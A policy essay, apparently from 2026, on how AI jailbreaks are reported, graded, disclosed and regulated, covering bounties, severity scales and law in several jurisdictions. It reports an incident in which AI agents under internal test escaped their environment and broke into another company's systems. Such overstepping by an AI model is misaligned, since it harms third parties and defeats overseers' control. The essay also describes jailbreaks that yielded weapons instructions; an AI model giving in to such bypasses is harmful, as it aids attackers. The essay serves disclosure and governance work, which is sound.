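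Stamos worried most about the precedent. He told Axios that the government had established that American models "can't do defensive security research". That was an overstatement, because Mythos 5 returned to some defenders ten days later and Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions on looking for flaws. But the order still gave developers a good reason to block borderline security work, since wrongly refusing a request annoys one programmer and a single embarrassing answer might take the whole product offline.

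### Licensing without a licence

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, a week before Fable 5 came out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-enabled attacks. It also told federal agencies to design, by August 1, a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release, and the two could choose trusted partners to use it early.

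The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the executive order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new order. This was odd because the framework was not due until August, so Anthropic had to satisfy a procedure that nobody had written yet. Anthropic had let the government test the model, announced the release date and heard no objection, which is presumably close to what a voluntary framework would have required.

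Four days after the shutdown, the journalist Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime for leading AI models but didn't want to admit it. A source had already told Axios the same thing in almost the same words, adding that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. An administration official more or less confirmed this, saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

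Kahn's claim is formally wrong, because no US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and the only company that received such an order was free of it within three weeks. But companies respond to what they expect the government to do. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a critical commentary on the episode, quotes an observer who describes Meta as the only big developer still resisting pressure to submit its models for voluntary review.

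Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the executive order. His answer leaves little doubt that the procedure isn't really voluntary, since the government is threatening to restrict the products of companies that skip it. For models with Mythos-level hacking ability, "licensing in practice" is a fair description.

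Some supervision of such models is reasonable, and in its June 12 statement Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Informal licensing lacks most of what makes a licence bearable for developers. A phone call from another company on a Thursday night can be followed by a shutdown on Friday, and a developer doesn't know which abilities trigger a review, how many jailbreaks are too many, how long officials may take or where it can appeal.

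## How jailbreaks are reported, graded and published

Amazon could phone US officials about the bypass its researchers had found, but a researcher working alone usually has to start with a web form or an email address. Her options depend heavily on which company made the model and what the jailbreak unlocks.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher has a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public bug bounty for safety problems, but excluded jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information that a search engine would easily find. The company may still pay her if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

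Her better option is OpenAI's private biology programme. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. She has to apply, state her affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the rules of the current programme's predecessor, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the full reward went to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. A method that works gradually over a long conversation would apparently not have qualified, although OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

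Anthropic began testing payments for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, when no technology company had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and in return they get free access to a test version of the newest model and its classifiers.

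A researcher who doesn't want to join can use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, which is for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats and mentions neither payment nor an NDA. For jailbreaks that concern hacking, Anthropic opened a separate programme when Fable 5 returned in July. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call this markedly more transparent than usual. For other jailbreaks, Anthropic gives an email address in the rules of its ordinary security bounty.

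Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety nonprofit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They argue that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's public form is an exception for biology, but the complaint seems largely fair for chemical weapons and for the other companies.

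Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave could use these to mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but not to describe the method that produced it. xAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, as did Mindgard when it reported violent images in 2026.

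The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-. The grade covers much more than reporting, which may be why Google did as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks.

### What the researcher signs and who grades her work

Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may tell people that it exists and that they take part, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so someone who signed it presumably couldn't reveal that the company had taken months to respond.

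Some secrecy is necessary, because a working prompt is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and attackers could learn what is worth asking from a list of test questions about weapons. These reasons don't justify withholding the date of a report or the time a fix took. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's paper, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". One user of the technology forum Hacker News, who described the work as close to his interests, thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". These two comments are weak evidence that NDAs deter good testers, but the agreements probably deter some people.

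The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find an ordinary security flaw to report it separately to every AI service it affects. Anthropic's biology NDA contains no permission to do this, so a researcher whose jailbreak also works on Gemini would need Anthropic's consent or a lawyer's opinion before telling Google.

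The developer then grades the jailbreak. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and its own discretion to decide how much harmful information is "substantial". OpenAI does the same for partial successes. Both companies have an incentive to reject universal jailbreaks, because they like to announce that a model withstood outside testing. Gleave's team has personal contacts at many developers, but he still finds that they dispute severity, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee to act on a finding. Researchers, by contrast, benefit from higher grades, which bring them more money and attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals, which would help reduce both biases.

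### How disclosure works for software

In ordinary software, coordinated disclosure lets the finder of a flaw put pressure on a company without immediately helping attackers. She reports the flaw privately, gives the company a limited period, often a few months, to repair it, and then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has handled cases that affect several companies. It receives the report, contacts each company, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory after the fix, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

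This works well partly because engineers can usually correct the faulty code in software and check that the attack now fails every time. A developer who learns of a jailbreak, by contrast, typically trains a classifier on examples of it, which blocks most versions of the method but not all. Anthropic's June classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but someone who kept trying might still get through. Monitoring would probably notice the repeated attempts.

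In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Finding a bypass might take a very long time, but one always exists. A developer and a researcher who agree to publish "after the fix" therefore need to define "fixed", for example as a maximum success rate for the reported method and close variations on it.

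Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. The record supports both views, since OpenAI has often blocked a known wording quickly while reworded versions kept working. But slow repairs are a poor reason not to accept reports, because a company that needs a year to fix a problem should want to hear about it early.

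In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluation group Transluce tries to separate "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability is a clearly undesirable flaw that could soon cause real harm and has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce warns developers about these before publishing. It counts universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in biology and cybersecurity as vulnerabilities, but classes most other problems with safeguards as behavioral flaws. The requirement for a fix is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because researchers should be most reluctant to publish a dangerous jailbreak that has no fix.

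A fix to a closed model reaches all users at once, whereas customers can take months to install a software update, and meanwhile attackers can study the update to learn what was wrong. A researcher could therefore safely publish a jailbreak soon after the developer fixes it, if it worked only on that closed model. If it also works on a competitor's model or an open-weight one, publishing it exposes those models too.

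### Publishing early or waiting

The best argument for early publication is that private reports often achieve little. OpenAI acted on Mindgard's findings only after the BBC asked about them. Customers and lawmakers also learn from publication that a product is less safe than they thought. And if a jailbreak is already circulating on Discord, keeping it out of the news mainly protects the developer's reputation.

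The argument for waiting to publish a jailbreak is that people who could never have found it themselves will copy it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. If the reports are right, they are better evidence of organised demand for jailbreaks than anything in the documented school attacks, though they don't show that the group got useful answers.

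Publishing a jailbreak lets more people misuse it, so it reduces total misuse only if the developer fixes the problem much sooner. Suppose one person a day independently finds and misuses a jailbreak, and the developer takes 60 days to act on a private report. That makes 60 cases of misuse. If the researcher posts the jailbreak instead, the developer fixes it in five days, but 20 people a day misuse it in the meantime, which makes 100 cases. The developer would have to fix it in three days to break even. The break-even time is the same whether the jailbreak produces insults or help with weapons, but the total harm from insults may be small enough that the public's interest in knowing outweighs it.

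Jailbreaks may also be so common that hiding one achieves little. Research involving Barton-Cooper or Gleave combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A skilled attacker who can't find one of these will probably find another. Secrecy does more to stop people who can only paste in jailbreaks written by others, and they far outnumber skilled attackers.

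A researcher can also disclose that a jailbreak exists without publishing the prompt. She could name the model, describe in general terms what it revealed and give the date of her report. This puts pressure on the developer and gives attackers almost no help, but nobody can check the claim, so the developer can call it exaggerated. It still seems the right choice for a weapons jailbreak that remains unfixed when an embargo runs out. Someone who finds a software flaw would often publish everything at that point, but a working prompt for biological weapons could do damage far out of proportion to the developer's negligence.

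Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar arrangement in which NDAs would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that developers and governments also need a common way to rate how serious jailbreaks are. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon and other partners to grade jailbreaks used for hacking. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

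Graders score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if an expert has to pick out the few answers that work.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the method works on. A method that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
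- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with chat models it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the method hasn't changed. This is sensible, and it gives developers and researchers a concrete way to discuss the harm early publication can do.

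Graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. Because the levels rise exponentially, adding points roughly multiplies the risks. For example, if twice as many attackers can get a jailbreak, the danger roughly doubles, whatever the jailbreak does. But a famous, easy prompt that gives attackers nothing useful would still get points for being famous and easy. Anthropic therefore has graders stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero.

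Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include an exceptionally dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another. The rule makes it harder for a developer to downgrade an embarrassing result. A developer could still give low scores on the axes from the start, so the rule helps only if outsiders can check those scores.

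### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that someone had jailbroken a model to find it that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have been serious because it would have given an attacker a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew how to defend.

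If the jailbreak had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, so its provisional level could have been too low. The rule for raising levels covers this case, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies a higher level.

Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time of grading, so its score can fall without any change in the model. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today has a capability gain of zero, and therefore a level of zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

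Scoring a jailbreak against abilities that people already have is the right way to measure what it adds, but the scores don't measure the overall risk from hacking. Once open-weight models without safeguards match today's best closed model at hacking, many jailbreaks that are serious now will drop to CJS-0 because everyone will have the same dangerous ability. A government that tracked only these scores would see the risk from jailbreaks fall and could miss the rising risk from hacking.

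Anthropic also has a stake in this rule. According to its own tests, weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the bypass that led to the June shutdown would score zero. The rule is still a good one, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a jailbreak of its own model scores zero.

### CNAS's four axes and a prompt for hateful text

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier. "Universality" is similar to Anthropic's breadth but covers any subject, not only hacking. "Depth" is whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, with low ratings for anything already available. "Diffusion" is how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak, and it treats publishing a general technique differently from publishing a prompt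 ready to paste.

CNAS's scheme is easier to apply to different subjects, and depth is a useful addition because a model that completes a whole attack is much more dangerous than one that answers a question. But CNAS doesn't assign points or give a rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on every rating and still disagree about the response. CNAS proposes that two US agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and authorise publication. The government's response could then range from having the developer patch the jailbreak to cutting off public access.

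The two schemes give quite different pictures of a widely copied prompt that makes a model write racist abuse and nothing else:

| Scheme | Axis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | Zero, so grading stops at CJS-0 |
| Anthropic | Breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability | Not scored |
| CNAS | Universality | Medium, since it works for many requests on one subject |
| CNAS | Depth | Low if it works only for single replies |
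| CNAS | Unlocks | Low, since people can already write such text |
| CNAS | Diffusion | Highest, since the prompt itself is public |

CJS-0 is a fair result on a scale for cyberattacks, but it does not show that the prompt is harmless. CNAS's scheme at least records that many people have the prompt. Neither scheme measures how many people see the abuse, whether it targets a particular person or whether anyone can take it down.

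Fake nudes are even harder to grade. A jailbreak that produced them might score close to zero under Anthropic's logic, despite the harm to the person in each picture, because specialised tools could already make such images before Grok did. Starting with capability gain makes sense for biological weapons or hacking, where a person's lack of skill often prevents the harm. A scale for harassment should instead start with the number of victims, how widely the material spreads and how long it stays online.

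### Who should own the scale

For nearly two decades, organisations have used a shared score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The software security newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that they relied on it too much, because the basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers use a flaw. It cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by this score alone worked no better than choosing at random. A jailbreak scale could fail in the same way. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot, and Anthropic's four axes don't capture that difference.

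Resilient Cyber also warns that a scale run by the companies it grades will lack credibility. It suggests that an independent body run the scale instead, preferably OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the argument for an independent body doesn't depend on choosing OWASP.

So far an industry group has taken on the work instead. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A shared scale is better than six private ones, but these companies would still write the rules for grading their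 own products, and xAI isn't a member.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give reporting and grading to a third-party clearing house. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and the clearing house would check her identity, grade the jailbreak with help from specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Developers would get a limited period to fix it, after which the researcher could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded reward. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took. Those figures would be useful because outsiders can rarely measure an exposure window today.

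Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the first piece of this already exists. In July 2026, academics at six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the CERT Coordination Center. This saves researchers from having to find the right inbox at each company. The project is at an early stage, though, and depends on developers choosing to respond. A report to xAI, for example, is more effective coming from CERT only if the company worries about ignoring a body that governments and other companies trust.

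Developers already have a narrower arrangement among themselves, an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement.

In public, developers mostly object to treating jailbreaks like ordinary bugs. Google doubts that quick repairs are possible, and OpenAI's public bounty favours flaws with "discrete remediation steps". A clearing house could meet this objection by allowing longer deadlines for problems that need new training. Legal risk is harder to deal with, since an independent record of every report would also help plaintiffs' lawyers. That risk may give developers a reason to stay away, but it hardly justifies their absence from the public's point of view.

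The clearing house would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model. It would need excellent security or would have to delete prompts after each fix. It would also receive many worthless reports. Anthropic already reserves the right to close AI-written security reports that are theoretical or wrong, and jailbreak claims are even easier to generate.

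### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a model for harmful output usually breaks the developer's usage policy, even if she intends to report everything she finds. Many companies offer security researchers a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work. Anthropic's security bounty rules of May 2026 include one but put jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher who sends a jailbreak to the email address in those rules can't be sure that the promise covers her.

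The conditions also fit jailbreaks badly. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists, and Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. One harmful answer is enough to prove a narrow jailbreak, but to prove a universal one, a researcher has to collect harmful answers to many different questions, which looks much more like misuse.

Developers seem unlikely to sue an honest tester. The main US hacking law probably doesn't apply if she uses her own account, and suing her would bring the developer terrible publicity. She is much more likely to lose her account, and Anthropic's safe harbour promises only that it won't take legal action. Losing the account could be the more serious threat to someone who tests models for a living. Developers could fix this cheaply by extending the safe harbour to jailbreaks and giving registered testers separate accounts,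 as Anthropic does with the test access in its biology programme.

A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children even for a test, so a researcher who suspects that an image generator will produce them can't check without risking prosecution.

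## What the law asks of developers in the EU, the US, the UK and China

Criminal law restricts the people who test models, but few laws specify what a developer must do after someone finds a jailbreak. The EU, California and New York have passed laws about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. The UK regulates illegal content on certain online services, and China regulates what chatbots may write. The rules that apply to a jailbreak therefore depend on what it gets the model to do and where the developer offers the model.

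### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

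The Act doesn't define how well a safeguard must resist jailbreaks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, but the Code sets no pass mark. Companies may also comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it.

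Signatories always have to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. They also have to look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. Hateful text isn't one of the four, so a company has to consider it only if its own analysis finds a risk on a very large scale.

The developer has to report a jailbreak as a serious incident only if the model's involvement led to actual harm, and the deadline depends on the type of harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The Code allows ten days for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer then has to send updates every four weeks and a final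 report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment also made the office solely responsible under the Act for systems that a company builds on its own model. OpenAI therefore deals with one office for ChatGPT instead of 27 national authorities. The same amendment postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but did not change the duties on powerful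 models.

### California and New York

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

These large developers have to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and use outside testers. With each new model, they also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for safeguards. Each company chooses its own, but it can face a penalty for breaking its published framework or making misleading statements about it. Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried to use this rule, claiming that OpenAI had released a coding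 model without safeguards that the company's framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed the claim.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A jailbreak that helps a hacker who directs each step doesn't fit any of these.

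SB 53 also contains a kind of uplift test. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is stricter than Anthropic's severity scale, which also takes rival models into account. Under SB 53, a developer whose chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent couldn't excuse itself because an open-weight model would have explained it too.

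Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a theft of the model or loss of control that injures or kills someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer, but not a user deceiving the model. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

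New York's law is nearly the same as California's but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these rules do not take effect until January 1, 2027. The Act also creates a state office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. That office could perhaps require reports of serious jailbreaks, though it is unclear whether California's agency could do the same. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

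An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how high California's reporting threshold is. AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A state official told lawmakers that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company then asked California to extend the law to dangerous conduct by models still in training or testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The change would probably have covered the break-in, but not a jailbreak that someone posts after a model's release.

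### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain has no law specifically about catastrophic risks from AI models. Its main law for chatbots is the Online Safety Act. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share content with one another, searches the internet, or produces pornography. A chatbot that does none of these is outside the Act, however many people use it.

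A service covered by the Act has to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. But the law firm Taylor Wessing questions whether text from a company's own chatbot counts as regulated content, even on a covered platform. The Act mainly regulates what users post, and a chatbot under the company's control isn't clearly a user. There is much less doubt once a person copies the chatbot's text into a post.

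On December 8, 2026, the UK government opened a consultation on covering more chatbots. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), it acknowledges that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections today. The proposals would require more services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could impose the same fines as under the current Act. The government is also seeking views on image, video and audio generators and on tools that act for a user. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

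The UK government announced in February 2026 that it would seek the power to do this, after Ofcom found that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service over illegal images. Closing the gap will therefore have taken at least a year. The proposed duties would also cover only illegal content, and much racist abuse is legal in Britain.

### China's rules and its refusal test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have been in force since August 15, 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company develops or uses only internally. Providers must not generate content that promotes ethnic hatred, discrimination, violence or pornography. They also must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, a charge the government uses against its critics.

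In China, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and spreading it, retrain the model or take similar measures, and report it to the authorities.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical requirements for that assessment. The provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on subjects including forbidden political content, hatred and discrimination. It must test the model on at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The model may refuse no more than 5% of another set of at least 300 questions that it should answer. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register its chatbot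 effectively has to meet it.

The second figure limits false positives, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything that mentions race or politics. This is a good idea that the Western laws lack. The first figure protects against jailbreaks much less than it seems to, because the standard has no separate pass mark for questions wrapped in a jailbreak. A model can refuse nearly every plain question and still answer when someone pastes in a jailbreak prompt, as GPT-3.5 did with questions about fraud in 2023.

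### A racist prompt, two days after release

Suppose a large American company releases a new chatbot on a Monday. The chatbot can search the web and runs on a closed model large enough to meet all the thresholds above. On Wednesday someone posts a prompt that makes it write racist abuse and threats. Thousands of people try the prompt, and some send the results to real people. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so suppose the prompt also works on a popular Chinese chatbot.

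| Place | Must the developer report it? | Does it breach a duty? | Who can act? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Only if it leads to serious harm | Probably not under the AI Act | AI Office | 15 days to report serious harm to health; no fixed time for a repair |
| California | No | Not under SB 53 | Attorney general, under consumer law | No deadline |
| New York | No, even after January 1 | Not under the RAISE Act | Attorney general, under consumer law | No deadline |
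| UK | No | Only if the Act covers the output and the company took too few precautions | Ofcom | No fixed deadline |
| China | Yes | Yes, the output is prohibited | Cyberspace Administration | "Promptly" |

The answer under EU law could change if the threats made a victim seriously ill, because the Code covers harm to mental health. But the developer might not find out, because it sees the conversation and not what the user does with the text afterwards. If users post the abuse on a social network, the network has to deal with illegal posts under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, but removing them doesn't stop the chatbot from writing more.

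In the United States, the First Amendment protects most racist abuse but not real threats, though the user who sends a threat is easier to prosecute than the company whose chatbot wrote it. State attorneys general could still argue that the company had misled customers about its safeguards, and they have shown that they don't need an incident report to act. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that fifteen of them warned OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, and California's attorney general served a subpoena on September 30.

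In Britain, a web search feature brings a chatbot under the Online Safety Act, but it is doubtful whether the Act covers abuse the model writes without searching. If it does, one successful jailbreak doesn't prove a breach, because the company has to take proportionate steps, not guarantee a result. Ofcom would look at whether the company had assessed the risk and how it reacted to the jailbreak. An investigation could take a long time, as the unresolved case against X over Grok suggests.

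China's law is by far the clearest of the four, and would require the provider to act on a jailbreak at once. But it is clear because the state decides what a chatbot may write about almost anything, so the same duty would apply to a prompt that got the chatbot to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

### The same event with a weapons prompt

A prompt that gets detailed help with a biological weapon is a far more serious bypass, but if nobody is known to have used that help, the reporting duties change little.

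In the EU, the jailbreak still does not count as a serious incident, because nobody has been hurt. But the duty to keep safeguards robust applies, because biological weapons are one of the Code's four risks. If the jailbreak undermined the developer's case that the model was safe enough, the developer would have to reconsider its risk assessment and send the AI Office an updated report. The office could order a repair and, in the worst case, have the model withdrawn.

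California would not require a report either, because a published jailbreak creates a catastrophic risk and the law requires a report only when that risk results in harm. Even an attack that killed five people might not qualify, since the threshold is more than 50 people. The developer could be in breach if it had ignored its own framework, or if it kept telling the public that its biological safeguards worked after learning that they didn't. New York's rules will set a shorter deadline for reports, but they won't require one in this case either.

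The scope of Britain's Act is as uncertain as before, although sharing such instructions can be a terrorism offence. The UK AI Security Institute would probably offer to test a fix, but developers work with it voluntarily. In China, the provider would again have to stop the output and report it if the content was illegal. The refusal test would have given less warning, because its questions focus on politics, hatred and discrimination. The US government might respond fastest. In June it used export controls, rather than any of these safety laws, to take Fable 5 offline within a day of a reported bypass.

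### The gap between catastrophe laws and content laws

The catastrophe laws don't cover the racist prompt because it can't kill 50 people, and the content laws largely don't cover it because the chatbot writes to one person in private. Content laws developed around social networks, where the harm happens when others see a post. The chatbot company's software creates the material, but the law may not apply until someone shares it. The duty then falls on the network where it appears, and the chatbot company has no duty to act, even though it could stop the material at its source.

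The problem with the weapons prompt is different and probably worse. Lawmakers in the EU and the two states designed incident reporting around harm that has already occurred, which makes sense for a train crash. But the useful time to tell the government about a weapons jailbreak is before anyone uses it, when officials can still check the repair and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

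It makes sense to limit which jailbreaks developers must report, because universal jailbreaks are common enough that an agency receiving a report for each would soon stop reading them. A good rule could require reports only for jailbreaks that are broad, work reliably and give expert-level help with a listed weapon. Developers already have to measure most of this for their own risk assessments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

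Lawmakers also disagree about how much to trust the companies. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Belli (2026) objects in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that under both the AI Act and SB 53, the company runs the tests, picks the method and defines the harmful behaviour. He prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines what is safe and has public inspectors take samples.

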